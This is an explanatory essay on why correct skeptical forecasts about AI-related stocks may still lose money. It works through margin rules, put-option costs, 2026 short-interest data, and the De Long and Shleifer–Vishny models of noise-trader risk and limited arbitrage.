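# Market irrationality and the limits of arbitrage: why accurate skeptical forecasts of AI stocks may fail to pay off

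## From a correct forecast to a profitable bet

The limits of arbitrage are the costs and risks that stop informed investors from correcting a wrong price. An investor who thinks a share is too expensive can bet against it, but the price may rise further before it falls, and the investor has to cover the losses in the meantime. Many forecasters have called AI stocks overvalued. These are shares of listed companies whose prices depend heavily on AI spending or AI revenue, such as chipmakers, cloud companies and AI software firms. If some of these forecasters bet on that view and lost, the loss alone doesn't show whether they were mistaken about the price or it stayed too high for longer than they could afford to keep the bet.

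### Price, value and two ways to bet against a share

The price of a share is what the latest buyer paid for it. Its fundamental value is what the share's future cash payments are worth today, given the information available, and nobody can look that number up.

Harrow, an invented company, rents out AI chips. The best available estimate is that it will pay its shareholders nothing for five years, then close and pay them $64 a share. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year for the wait and the risk should pay no more than $64 ÷ 1.10⁵, or about $40 a share. If Harrow trades at $60, the mispricing, or gap between price and fundamental value, is about $20.

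Even in this simple case, the value depends on a judgment about the discount rate. Iowa State University's *Information, Bubbles, and the Efficient Markets Hypothesis* defines fundamental value by discounting future payments at the risk-free rate, roughly what a safe government bond pays. An investor who worries about risk will use a higher rate. Discounting at 5% instead of 10% makes Harrow worth $50, so two analysts who agree on all its future payments can still differ by $10 on its value.

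The most direct bet against Harrow is a short sale, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later. The *Investor Bulletin* on short sales from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, gives the example of an investor who sells at $60 a share. Buying back at $40 makes $20 a share before costs, while having to buy back at $80 loses $20. The possible loss is unlimited because there is no cap on a share price. The short seller also pays interest on the borrowed shares and owes the lender any dividend.

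Brokers protect themselves by requiring a cushion of cash or securities. When losses have used up the cushion, the broker issues a margin call, a demand for more money. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on margin accounts mainly covers people who buy shares with borrowed money and lose when the price falls. It warns that the broker may sell a customer's holdings without asking and that the customer has no right to extra time. A short seller faces the same problem when the price rises, but in that case the broker ends the bet by buying the shares back at the higher price.

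Buying a put option avoids margin calls. A put is the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date, and the buyer can lose only the premium, the price of the option. Say a one-year put on Harrow at $60 costs $8. If the share drops to $40 within the year, the right to sell it for $60 is worth $20 and the buyer is $12 ahead. If the drop comes a month after the option expires, the buyer has lost the $8.

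### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that AI is a bubble may mean any of these:

1. An AI business or technology will disappoint.
2. The company's shares are worth less than their price.
3. The price will fall.
4. The price will fall by a certain date.

People slide from one to another without noticing, and a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the next.

Suppose Harrow's managers promise shareholders $150 a share in five years, a skeptic predicts $64, and the skeptic turns out to be right. If the shares were trading at $30 when the skeptic made the forecast, buyers who wanted a return of 10% a year needed only about $48. The shares were therefore cheap, and anyone who sold them short because of the skeptic's correct forecast took the wrong side. Conversely, buyers at $60 need about $97 for the same return, and a company can grow fast and please its customers but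 still fall short of that.

A correct valuation doesn't determine where the price goes, either. Suppose Harrow again trades at $60 and is worth $40. As the payout comes nearer, the value rises by 10% a year, to $44 after one year, $48 after two, $53 after three and $58 after four. If the price stays at $60 throughout, nearly the whole gap closes without the price falling. The skeptic's valuation was exactly right, and buyers at $60 did badly, earning about 1.3% a year when 10% was the fair return. But a short seller who held until the payout also lost $4 a share, before fees and interest.

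The bet's payoff also depends on when the price falls. Harrow might rise from $60 to $120 before falling to $40. The forecast of a fall would be correct, but by then the put would have expired and the short seller might have failed to meet a margin call. John Maynard Keynes made the same point about an underpriced asset in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He argued that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you think is worth 30 if you also expect the market to value it at 20 in three months.

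Working professionals separate judgments about value from judgments about timing. Three well-known American short sellers gave interviews for The Economist's *AI bubble fears in focus* before AI stocks fell in 2026. Jim Chanos worried about exuberance like that of 2021 or the dot-com years. Carson Block saw no big bubble, because the most valuable companies had shown excellent earnings growth. Andrew Left thought a gradual deflation was possible, but not a crash. They disagreed about value, but all three thought it was impossible to predict when the market would turn. Left expected to recognize the turn only after missing the first 15 to 20% of the fall.

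A share price can fall a long way without having been too high. If investors had good reason to expect $97 from Harrow, $60 was a fair price given what they knew. If a rival then launches a better chip and the reasonable estimate drops to $64, the fair price falls to $40. Randall (2026), in *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?*, similarly reports research concluding that a correction in AI shares could be severe whether today's valuations are rational or speculative. A crash that follows a skeptic's warning is therefore evidence for the warning, but it does not prove that the shares were overpriced when the skeptic gave it.

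### Why the overpricing should not last, and why it might

The case against the skeptic is strong. If Harrow is worth $40 and trades at $60, every investor who knows this has a reason to sell. Their selling pushes the price down, and selling stays attractive until the price is close to $40. Economists call investors who trade against a mispricing in this way arbitrageurs. Noise traders, whose trades are not based on information about value, may bid the share up for a while, but on this argument they lose money to the better-informed investors who trade against them.

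Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* gives the standard account of market efficiency. In 1970 the economist Eugene Fama defined a market as informationally efficient if prices at each moment incorporate all available information about future values. Competition produces this result where traders can enter freely and information costs little, because anyone who finds a signal not yet reflected in the price will trade on it until it is.

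This puts the burden of proof on the forecaster. Professionals who would profit from Harrow's decline have read the same accounts and news, so a skeptic who forecasts $40 should be able to explain what those professionals have missed. A market can also be efficient even if its prices look wrong in hindsight. Malkiel (2003), in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics*, concedes that markets made egregious mistakes during the internet boom of the late 1990s, but maintains that investors could not reliably have exploited them beforehand.

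That concession separates the claim that nobody can dependably beat the market using available information from the claim that price equals fundamental value. The two claims often share a name. Iowa State University points out that some economists treat them as equivalent, although the absence of easy profits does not rule out a bubble.

Shleifer and Vishny argue in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) that betting against a mispricing takes capital and carries risk, because the mispricing can grow before it shrinks, and the arbitrageur has to cover the losses until it does. Most arbitrageurs also invest other people's money, and clients who see only the losses may withdraw it. The trading that would correct the price can therefore stop just when the price is furthest from value.

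Their opening example strips out every doubt about value. Two futures contracts promise delivery of the same German government bonds on the same day. One trades in London at DM240,000 and the other in Frankfurt at DM245,000. An arbitrageur buys the London contract, sells the Frankfurt one, deposits DM6,500 with the two exchanges as good-faith money, and is certain to be DM5,000 better off by the delivery date. Now the Frankfurt price rises to DM250,000. The arbitrageur must hand over DM5,000 at once. With enough cash in reserve the trade still cannot fail. Without it, the arbitrageur has to close the position at a loss, having been right about everything. (Shleifer and Vishny note that the real contracts differed slightly, which made the real trade riskier still.)

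A skeptic about AI stocks is worse placed than this arbitrageur, because there is usually no twin share trading at the correct price, and there is no delivery date on which price must equal value. Borrowing shares also costs money. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010), a survey of the research, groups the obstacles into risk, the costs of short selling, limits on borrowing and margin, and a shortage of arbitrageurs' own capital.

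Both sides expect the typical bet against an expensive share to be a hard way to make money. Believers in efficient markets think the price already reflects what the skeptic knows, while Shleifer and Vishny think acting on that knowledge is costly. A losing short sale therefore does little to show which side is right. Deciding between them requires cases in which somebody can establish the value without relying on the price.

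### The saying about staying solvent

Traders have a proverb for this: "The market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent." People usually credit it to Keynes, and Northwestern University's *Quotable Keynes* links it to a losing bet against the German mark in 1920.

Nobody has found the sentence in Keynes's writings. *Keynes*, Zweig's 2011 Wall Street Journal column, quotes Donald Moggridge, an authority on Keynes at the University of Toronto, as saying "there is no evidence" for the attribution. Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky told an investment adviser in 2003 that he thought the line was apocryphal. Zweig offered ten dollars to the first reader who could supply a primary source, and Ritholtz (2019), in *Assume Nothing; Question Everything; Verify All*, found no sign that anyone had claimed the money.

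Ritholtz reports that Quote Investigator, a website that traces quotations, found the saying's earliest printed use in a February 1993 Forbes column by the financial analyst A. Gary Shilling. The quotation site WIST (2017) dates the column to February 15 and gives the wording as "Markets can remain irrational a lot longer than you and I can remain solvent."

It is less clear whether Shilling coined the line. Zweig remembered hearing it around the Forbes offices in the late 1980s. Popik's collection of early uses includes a 1995 post in an online futures forum that calls it "an old trading saying" and a Business Week snippet, dated 1992 with the month in doubt, that credits it to Keynes. If the 1992 date is right, the false credit is older than Shilling's column. It is safest to describe Shilling's as the earliest firmly dated use of a line that was probably already in circulation.

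The attribution stuck partly because the proverb fits Keynes's own experience. In May 1920, according to *Speculative consequences of the peace*, his short positions in European currencies brought him to the brink of bankruptcy. His view of the currencies hadn't changed, but he needed a loan from the financier Ernest Cassel to keep the same positions. In the end he made an overall profit. His published advice is close to the proverb in substance. An investor who means to ignore short-term swings, Keynes wrote, "needs greater resources for safety" and should borrow little or nothing.

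The economist John Quiggin also looked for a citation and found none, and in *Chasing quotes* (2003) he suspected that the informal "you" was not Keynes's style. He advised anyone who spots a bubble to avoid owning the overpriced assets rather than short them. Staying out carries no risk of a margin call, but it means missing any gains before the fall. The proverb also takes the market's irrationality for granted, when that is the point in dispute, and a short seller who has run out of money can always say the market was irrational.

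### Why AI stocks raise the question now

AI stocks are an ongoing test because so much money depends on them and the signs conflict. The Economist reported that on conventional measures American shares were about as expensive as in the dot-com bubble, or more so, and that big technology firms were set to invest $5 trillion by 2030. It cited JPMorgan Chase's estimate that justifying this investment would take about $600 billion a year in extra revenue. The earnings growth that persuaded Block points the other way. Even the 2026 decline, which had left the chipmaker Nvidia 48% below its high by late November, has not settled the matter. Martin (2026), in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, thought any reasonable person could see the signs of an unsustainable boom, while Mackintosh (2026), in *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, still questioned whether there had been a bubble at all.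 A large fall also does not vindicate every earlier warning. If a skeptic calls a share too expensive at $100, and it climbs to $300 and then loses 48%, it still stands at $156. The skeptic may still have been right about its value at the time, but showing this requires the price on the day of the forecast, the information then available, and a clear statement of which of the four claims the skeptic was making.

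## What it costs to hold a bet against AI stocks

The amount of money backing a short sale mainly determines how far the share can rise before the seller has to give up. In the US, the Federal Reserve's *Credit by Brokers and Dealers (Regulation T)* requires the account to hold at least 150% of the shares' market value when the short sale is made. The sale brings in 100%, so the investor has to add the other 50%, called the initial margin.

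After that, the Federal Reserve's rule doesn't require more money just because the price has moved. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, sets that requirement, called the maintenance margin. For shares trading at $5 or more, FINRA's *Interpretations of Rule 4210* requires the investor's own stake in the account to stay at or above 30% of the shorted shares' current value or $5 a share, whichever is larger.

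Suppose an investor shorts one share at 100 and deposits 50. The account now holds 150 in cash, and the investor owes one share. At a price of P, the investor's stake is 150 − P, and the rule requires at least 0.3P. The stake falls to that minimum when P = 150 ÷ 1.3, or about 115. So a rise of about 15% triggers a margin call, and by then the investor has lost nearly a third of the deposit.

An investor with more money can deposit it and keep the short open. The investor's own deposits must total 1.3P − 100 when the price is P, which is 56 at a price of 120, 160 at 200 and 290 at 300.

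These are minimums, and brokers may require more. At a broker that requires 40% instead of 30%, the margin call comes at 107. Hedge funds often use portfolio margining, in which the requirement depends on the combined risk of all their positions. The Federal Reserve exempts such accounts from its rule, so a fund's margin call may come well above or below 115. FINRA's notice of its changes to Rule 4210 (2026) concerns day trading, and the 30% minimum still stands.

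Price moves of this size are common in AI stocks. The AI developer Anthropic went public at $83 a share in November 2026. The shares peaked at $115 and then fell to $76 on November 24, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). An investor who managed to borrow shares and short them at $76, with the minimum deposit of $38 a share, would have faced a margin call at about $88. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) reported that the shares stood about 45% above the offer price by December 4. At that price, roughly $120, the short position would have lost $44 a share on a deposit of $38 within ten days.

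### A short small enough to survive

Betting less lets an investor withstand a larger price rise. An investor with 100 of capital who shorts 20 worth of shares has 120 in the account. If the price rises to m times its starting level, the shares owed are worth 20m. The margin call comes when 120 = 1.3 × 20m, or m = 4.6, so the price can more than quadruple before the call. The table repeats this calculation for other position sizes, excluding interest and fees and assuming the investor never adjusts the position.

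| Shares shorted per 100 of capital | Margin call when the price reaches | Profit if the price instead halves |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (the legal maximum) | 1.15 times the start | 100 |
| 100 | 1.5 times | 50 |
| 50 | 2.3 times | 25 |
| 20 | 4.6 times | 10 |
| 10 | 8.5 times | 5 |

Nvidia, the best-known AI stock, rose about eightfold, from roughly $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, according to *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026), a statistical study of AI-related shares. An investor who shorted 20 per 100 of capital at $18 would have faced a margin call at about $83, a 4.6-fold rise. To hold the position to $147 without a margin call, the investor could have shorted no more than about 10 per 100, and would still have been down by roughly three quarters of the capital. The most this smaller short could ever have earned was 10, if Nvidia had become worthless.

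The skeptic in this example was probably wrong about value as well as timing. According to Thoelcke (2026), in *Is the AI Trade Broken, or Did Hedge Funds Just Get Squeezed?*, Nvidia reported revenue of $96 billion for a single quarter in 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. But a broker calculates margin the same way for a short seller who is wrong as for one who is early, without considering the stock's fundamental value.

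A short position also grows as it loses money and shrinks as it makes money. An investor with 100 of capital might have a short of 20. If the price doubles, the short is worth 40 and the capital has fallen to 80, so the bet has grown from 20% of the portfolio to 50%. If the price triples, both are 60 and the bet is 100% of the portfolio. If the price halves, the short is worth 10 against capital of 110, or about 9%, and the investor has to short more to keep the bet from shrinking. A losing holding of shares, by contrast, becomes a smaller part of the portfolio as the price falls.

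Most professional investors have risk limits and won't let a losing position grow from 20% of their capital to 100%. They cut it back as the price rises, which keeps them in business but can turn a correct forecast into a loss. Suppose two investors each start with 100 and short 20 worth of a stock, whose price rises from 100 to 200 and then falls to 50. The one who leaves the position alone makes a profit of 10. The other has 80 left after the price doubles and resets the short to 20% of that, or 16. The fall from 200 to 50 then earns 75% of 16, or 12. This investor finishes with 92, an 8% loss, despite correctly forecasting that the price would halve and holding a short throughout.

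Cutting back a short position also means buying shares. When many short sellers do this at once, their purchases push the price up and force others to buy, which is known as a short squeeze. Michael Ball, a Bloomberg News markets strategist quoted by Thoelcke, thought this explained a bounce in AI stocks during the November 2026 sell-off, with traders being forced out of their shorts and closing their puts. This is one commentator's interpretation of a few days' trading, and Nvidia was falling again by November 12, but it illustrates that short sellers still risk a squeeze after prices have begun to drop.

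### Buying a new put every year

A skeptic who buys puts doesn't face margin calls, but puts expire, so a skeptic who doesn't know what year the stock will fall has to keep buying them. The price of each put depends mostly on how much traders expect the stock to move.

Option traders express this as implied volatility. Volatility is the standard deviation of a share's returns over a year, so at 40% a gain or loss of up to about 40% is ordinary, something to expect in roughly two years out of three. Implied volatility is the figure that makes the standard pricing formula, Black–Scholes, agree with what an option actually costs. For a put that gives the right to sell at today's price, and with an interest rate of zero and no dividends, the formula reduces to

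cost ÷ share price = 2N(σ√T ÷ 2) − 1,

where σ is the volatility, T the number of years and N the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.4 and T = 1 this is 2 × 0.5793 − 1, or 15.9% of the share price. At 60% volatility it is 23.6%. On Nvidia at $168.89, its close on November 10, 2026, the formula gives about $27 a share at 40% and $40 at 60%.

Suppose a share starts at 100 and rises 30% a year. A forecaster who expects it to halve buys a one-year put on one share every January, with a strike price equal to that day's share price. One year the forecast comes true, and the share ends the year at half its January price.

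| Year in which the price halves | Share price at start of year | Premium that year | All premiums so far | Payout | Total profit | Share price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 50.0 | 34.1 | 50 |
| 2 | 130 | 20.6 | 36.5 | 65.0 | 28.5 | 65 |
| 3 | 169 | 26.8 | 63.2 | 84.5 | 21.3 | 85 |
| 4 | 220 | 34.8 | 98.1 | 109.9 | 11.8 | 110 |
| 5 | 286 | 45.3 | 143.4 | 142.8 | −0.5 | 143 |
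| 6 | 371 | 58.9 | 202.2 | 185.6 | −16.6 | 186 |

A forecaster who is three years early still makes about 12 after paying 98 in premiums, which is nearly the share's starting price. A forecaster who is four years early makes no profit. In both cases, the share price has just halved but is still higher than on the day of the first warning.

The assumed growth rate of 30% helps the skeptic. Because the skeptic insures one share each year, a rising price makes the last put much bigger than the earlier ones, so its payout is larger relative to the premiums already lost. If the share instead stays at 100 until it halves, the profit shrinks to 2.4 when the fall comes in the third year and becomes a loss of 13.4 when it comes in the fourth.

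Many people would rather spend a fixed sum on these puts each year. Every dollar spent returns $3.15 in the year when the price halves, so the buyer comes out ahead only if that happens within three years, however fast the share price rises beforehand. That is a short time for a forecast about a technology boom to come true.

Volatility matters just as much. At 60% volatility, with the share again rising 30% a year, a forecaster already loses money overall if the crash comes in the third year. The timing of the crash within the year also matters. If the share climbs another 30% in the fourth year and then halves, it ends only 35% below the put's fixed price, the payout is 77 instead of 110, and the forecaster loses 21 overall. Selling the put before it expires can recover some of this loss, but the forecaster then has to choose when to sell. The assumption of zero interest makes less difference.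 At a 4% rate, the first put would cost 13.7 rather than 15.9, though the forecaster would forgo 4% interest on the money spent on premiums.

A skeptic can sometimes save money by buying a longer option. At 40% volatility, a three-year put on a share priced at 100 costs 27, while three successive one-year puts cost 48 if the share price doesn't change. But the three-year put's exercise price stays at 100 even if the share rises. If the share rises to 169 in two years and then halves to 85, the three-year put pays only 15, for a net loss of 12, while a forecaster who bought a new put each year gains 21. Long options suit someone who expects the price to stay flat and then collapse, and they do badly in the kind of boom that skeptics tend to complain about.

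Puts that pay only after a large fall are much cheaper. On the same assumptions, a one-year right to sell at 70 when the share is at 100 costs about 3.4. If the share price halves, the option pays 20, nearly six times the premium, but it pays nothing if the price falls by only 30%. (Such options usually trade at a higher implied volatility, so the real multiple is lower.) Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages, said in November 2025 that he had paid $1.84 a share for the right to sell the software company Palantir at $50 until 2027. Palantir traded at about $182 at the end of September. The options cost $9.2 million and covered shares worth about $912 million (the notional value). They would pay out at expiry only if the price had fallen more than 70% from its September level.

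Each of these premiums buys a chance of a payoff, so it isn't simply a fee. If 40% is an accurate forecast of the share's volatility, the put is worth 15.9 on average, counting both the years when it pays a lot and those when it pays nothing. A believer in efficient markets would say the table just shows one unlucky run for the buyer. The skeptic has to think that a crash is more likely, or will be deeper, than the option's price implies.

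The investor cannot get the same protection for less by combining other trades. Shorting a share and buying a call option, the right to buy the share back at a fixed price, caps the loss. If that fixed price is no higher than the short-sale price, the Federal Reserve requires no deposit beyond the sale's proceeds. But on the assumptions above, a call with a fixed price equal to today's share price also costs 15.9, and the combination pays exactly what the put pays.

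### Which AI stocks investors were shorting in 2026

Short selling appears to be heavier in the shares that are hardest to short, though one might expect the opposite if these costs were what kept skeptics out. Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Skepticism Map*, measured short interest (the number of shares currently sold short) as a percentage of the float (the shares that the public can trade). The median was 1.1% for the largest cloud companies and 16.8% for smaller firms that rent out AI chips. The rows on CoreWeave, one of these smaller firms, and on Nvidia use data from the firm ORTEX, published in Hillerberg's *Biggest short-interest movers, October 20, 2026* (2026) and *Nvidia short sellers beat GameStop* (2026).

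| Company or group | Share of float sold short | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cloud companies (median) | 1.1% | mid-year | Tunguz |
| Nvidia | 1.2% | November | Hillerberg |
| Business software and AI applications (median) | 8.9% | mid-year | Tunguz |
| Developer tools (median) | 9.5% | mid-year | Tunguz |
| AI cloud companies (median) | 16.8% | mid-year | Tunguz |
| CoreWeave | 23.7% | October | Hillerberg |
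| C3.ai (business software) | 32.2% | mid-year | Tunguz |
| SoundHound AI (voice software) | 36.3% | mid-year | Tunguz |

Short sellers had concentrated on companies that, as Tunguz puts it, still depend on future capital, future demand or future efficiency. Short selling of chipmakers as a group had fallen.

A small percentage of the float can still be a large amount of money. The 1.2% of Nvidia's float sold short was worth about $49 billion in November. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave shorts collected $806 million in paper profit in a single day* (2026) reported that CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% in one day in October, earning short sellers about $806 million on paper. This implies a total short position of roughly $5 billion. Short sellers had therefore bet about nine times as much against Nvidia as against CoreWeave, even though a larger share of CoreWeave's float was sold short.

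Some short sales are hedges rather than pessimistic bets. CoreWeave has issued convertible bonds, which their owners can exchange for shares, and some hedge funds buy the bonds and short the shares to profit from volatility while avoiding most of the risk in the share price. Bob Sloan, founder of the data firm S3 Partners, estimated that such hedging made up 30 to 40% of the shorting in CoreWeave and similar companies, according to Zhao (2026), writing in Chinese for the news site Wallstreetcn. Hillerberg thinks much of the shorting in Nvidia is probably hedging too. If Sloan's estimate is right, about 14 to 17 points of CoreWeave's 23.7% short interest would be pessimistic bets, which is still a lot.

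Analysts were just as divided about CoreWeave. In September, when the stock traded at $86.90, JP Morgan raised its price target to $125 and Rothschild & Co set one of $54, according to ORTEX News' *JP Morgan Upgrades CRWV — but Bears Keep Building* (2026). Short interest in the stock rose by nearly a fifth in the five sessions to September 24. In early November, short interest rose in 14 of 16 AI stocks, including some whose prices were rising, according to Equibles' *Short Interest Rose in 14 of 16 AI Stocks in Early November* (2026).

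These short sellers also pay a borrow fee, a yearly percentage of the shares' current value, so the fee grows if the stock rises. Shares of a huge company with few short sellers are usually easy to find, and the fee is well under 1% a year. For Nvidia, the fee therefore matters much less than margin. The fee can reach tens of percent when many people want to borrow shares from a small float, and the lender can raise it or ask for the shares back. At 20% a year, a short seller who waits eighteen months for a 30% fall pays the whole profit in fees. Sometimes there are no shares left to borrow. Buying puts doesn't avoid the fee, because the dealers who sell them usually short the shares to hedge and include the fee in the price.

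All this makes the low figure for Nvidia hard to interpret. Borrowing its shares was probably cheap, so a shortage of shares to borrow can't explain why skeptics didn't bet against the stock. Perhaps they remembered the eightfold rise and feared another margin call, or perhaps most professionals who had looked at Nvidia's earnings didn't think the shares were overpriced.

Hillerberg estimates that short sellers of Nvidia made $14.7 billion in ten trading days in the autumn, as the stock fell from $217.94 to $168.89. This was the largest such gain on any US stock in at least ten years, but it is weak evidence of skill at valuation. Part of the fall followed reports about the conduct of the chief executive, Jensen Huang, which no analysis of AI spending could have predicted. Short sellers made $5.7 billion on a single day, November 5, when investors sold AI stocks more widely. They had also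 slightly reduced their positions just before the first report, from 313 million shares to 304 million. The estimate covers only those two weeks, and anyone who had shorted Nvidia at $18 and never closed the position still had a large loss at $168.89, more than nine times the price at which they had sold.

### Oracle, bonds and baskets

Some of the companies that skeptics most wanted to bet against had no public shares. Investors can't short a private company if nobody will lend them its shares, and they can't buy exchange-traded puts on it. Two of these companies went public in 2026: SpaceX, which also develops AI, in June and Anthropic in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Options on Anthropic started trading on November 23, according to the German report *Anthropic mit Optionsmarkt-Debüt* (2026), and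 almost 500,000 contracts had changed hands by noon the next day, with some traders betting on a further fall and others on a rebound. OpenAI was still unlisted.

Skeptics about OpenAI have therefore looked for listed companies that would suffer if it failed. They usually choose Oracle, a software and cloud company that has borrowed heavily to build data centers and whose largest customers include OpenAI. Shorting Oracle's shares involves all the costs described above, plus the risk that the shares rise even if OpenAI disappoints its investors. Oracle also sells databases to thousands of ordinary businesses, and it could find other tenants for its data centers.

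A credit default swap on Oracle's debt is a bet against the company with a fixed maximum loss. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss on Oracle's bonds if the company defaults. In early December 2025, five-year protection cost roughly 1.3% a year. Insuring $10 million of bonds would therefore cost $130,000 a year, or $650,000 over the full term. If Oracle defaulted and its bonds were worth 40 cents on the dollar, the swap would pay $6 million. The buyer can also profit without a default. If the market premium rose to 3% after a year, the buyer could sell the remaining four years of protection at 1.3% for up to $680,000. But swaps trade between institutions that have signed contracts with a dealer, and an ordinary investor can't buy one through a broker.

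Investors can also short bonds directly, including those of the big cloud companies, but the potential gain is modest. A ten-year bond that pays 5% a year loses about 7% of its price if investors begin to demand 6%. Until the short seller closes the position, they owe the lender the 5% annual interest, partly offset by what the sale proceeds earn. FINRA again sets a maintenance margin of 30%, or 5% of the bond's face value if that is more. Bond prices also move with government interest rates, so the short seller may end up betting on those rates too, unless they buy government bonds to offset that exposure.

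Shorting ten AI stocks instead of one makes the outcome less dependent on a single company's news, but one large winner can still outweigh the gains on the rest. Suppose a skeptic with 100 of capital takes ten short positions of 2 each. Nine of the shares halve, earning 9 in all, and the tenth rises eightfold, losing 14. The skeptic loses 5 overall despite being right about nine of the ten companies. In a boom with a few enormous winners, a basket has a good chance of containing one.

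### What the 2006 skeptics could buy

The investors who bet against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis often come up in discussions of AI stocks, but they had much better instruments than those available for betting against AI stocks. From 2005, dealers sold standardized credit default swaps on bonds backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). In January 2006, a group of banks launched the ABX, a set of indexes of these swaps. Protection on the slices rated BBB, near the bottom of investment grade, initially cost 1.54% a year, while protection on those rated BBB-minus, one notch lower, cost 2.67%.

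Three years of BBB-minus protection on 100 of bonds therefore cost about 8. Covering 100 of a volatile share for three years costs 48 with one-year puts if the price stays flat, or 27 with a single three-year put. The maximum payout is 100 in each case. The fixed budget that allowed three attempts at predicting a crash in a share would have lasted a mortgage skeptic about two decades if the premium had stayed the same.

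Some of that difference is hindsight. The premium was low because most investors thought losses on those bonds were very unlikely, and if they had been right, the swaps would have steadily lost money. But part of it arises because a bond repays only its face value, so investor enthusiasm could not have pushed a mortgage bond from 100 to 800. Buyers of protection did have to post collateral when the market moved against them, but the size of that move was limited.

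The closest current equivalent to the 2006 trade is probably the swap on Oracle, which at 1.3% a year was even cheaper than the BBB mortgage protection. But the swap pays out only if Oracle defaults on its debt. Oracle's shares could fall by half while the company kept paying its bondholders on time, and a skeptic who held the swap to maturity would get nothing.

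## Models in which informed investors fail to correct a price

The cost of a short sale can explain why one investor gives up a bet. It doesn't explain why a whole market of informed investors, some of them rich and patient, would leave a price wrong. Economists have built formal models of how this could happen, and three of them bear directly on a skeptic about AI stocks. In all three, the informed investors know that the price is wrong, so none of the trouble comes from doubt about value. (A separate family of models starts from disagreement about value combined with limits on short selling.)

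### Fear of what others will think next year

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) describes a market with two assets that pay the same fixed dividend forever. Investors can always exchange one of them, the safe asset, at a price of 1. The other exists in a fixed quantity, so its owners can sell it only for what other investors will pay. Its fundamental value is also 1 because it pays the same dividend.

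Each investor buys when young and must sell to the next generation when old. A fraction μ of every generation are noise traders, who misjudge the next price by an amount ρ, which is positive when they are optimistic and negative when they are pessimistic. This error varies unpredictably between generations, with an average of ρ* and a standard deviation of σ. The other investors are arbitrageurs, who know the asset's value and the noise traders' current mood, but not what the next generation's mood will be when they have to sell.

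An arbitrageur chooses the size of a bet by the rule

units held = expected gain per unit ÷ (2γ × variance of the next price),

where γ measures dislike of risk and a negative holding is a short sale. If the typical price swing doubles, the variance quadruples, and the arbitrageur bets only a quarter as much for the same expected gain. Since every arbitrageur holds back in this way, their trading moves the price toward 1 but not all the way. The price works out as

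p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²),

where r is the dividend, which is also the interest rate. The second term is the effect of today's mood compared with the usual mood, and the third is the effect of the usual mood. The last term is a discount that buyers demand because the next generation might be gloomier.

That discount always lowers the price. With r at 5%, σ at 0.2, γ at 0.5 and noise traders making up half the market, the discount is 0.18. If the noise traders are right on average, the asset trades at about 0.82, compared with its value of 1. If they overestimate the next price by 0.03 on average, the third term adds 0.30 and the average price is 1.12. So the risk of changing moods can't explain an overpriced AI stock by itself. Some traders must also be persistently too optimistic, and the risk then explains why short sellers don't cancel out their effect.

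The arbitrageurs' short lives represent anything that makes real investors care about the near future, such as frequent performance reviews. Suppose a share worth 100 trades at 120. On average a fifth of the gap closes each year, while new shifts in investor mood move the price up or down by about 20 a year (one standard deviation). A short seller who must close the position after one year expects to make 4 and has a 58% chance of a profit before costs. One who can wait ten years expects to make 18 and has a 70% chance. De Long and colleagues conclude that this kind of risk is an important deterrent only when moods last at least about as long as the arbitrageurs' horizons.

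The noise traders' errors also have to affect many assets at once. If noise traders misjudged each company separately, arbitrageurs could spread small bets over hundreds of shares and the risks would average out. Enthusiasm for AI in general could be broad enough to prevent this, but a craze for one small software firm would not be. Mispricing is worse when some investors keep a fixed proportion of their wealth in shares whatever the price, because fewer people are left to trade against the noise traders.

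### Clients who judge a manager by past returns

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the arbitrageurs are fund managers who know that an asset is worth 1 and that everyone else will learn this at date 3. Their clients don't understand the trade and see only the fund's returns. Pessimistic noise traders hold the price down at date 1, and at date 2 they either correct their mistake or become more pessimistic.

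There is one unit of the asset. The noise traders spend 1 − S on it, where S is the size of their pessimism, and the managers spend D. The price is therefore 1 − S + D. At date 1, S is 0.3 and the managers invest all of their 0.2, so the price is 0.90 and they own 0.2 ÷ 0.90 = 0.222 units.

Now S rises to 0.4. The clients' sensitivity to returns is 1.2, which means that a 10% loss shrinks the fund by 12%: 10% from the loss itself and 2% from withdrawals. The size of the fund and the price depend on each other, so both equations have to hold together:

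funds = 0.2 × (1.2 × price ÷ 0.90 − 0.2)

price = 1 − 0.4 + funds

The solution is a price of 0.764 and funds of 0.164. The managers now own 0.164 ÷ 0.764 = 0.214 units, so they have sold some of the asset. Yet anyone who buys at 0.764 is certain to make 31% by date 3, compared with 11% at the first price.

The clients are behaving reasonably, because they can't tell whether a loss comes from bad luck, deepening pessimism or a manager's lack of skill. But the result depends heavily on how strongly they react. The table shows solutions to the same equations for other strengths of reaction, again assuming that the managers invest everything at date 1.

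| Clients' response to the loss | Price at date 2 | Funds | Units held |
|---|---|---|---|
| They top the fund back up to 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| They neither add nor withdraw money (sensitivity 1) | 0.771 | 0.171 | 0.222 |
| Sensitivity 1.2 | 0.764 | 0.164 | 0.214 |
| Sensitivity 2 | 0.720 | 0.120 | 0.167 |
| Sensitivity 3 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |

In Shleifer and Vishny's example, withdrawals lower the price by less than 0.01, and the managers' inability to raise new money lowers it by about four times as much. The example shows that informed investors can sell at the worst moment, but withdrawals would have a large effect on the price only if clients were far more nervous than the example assumes.

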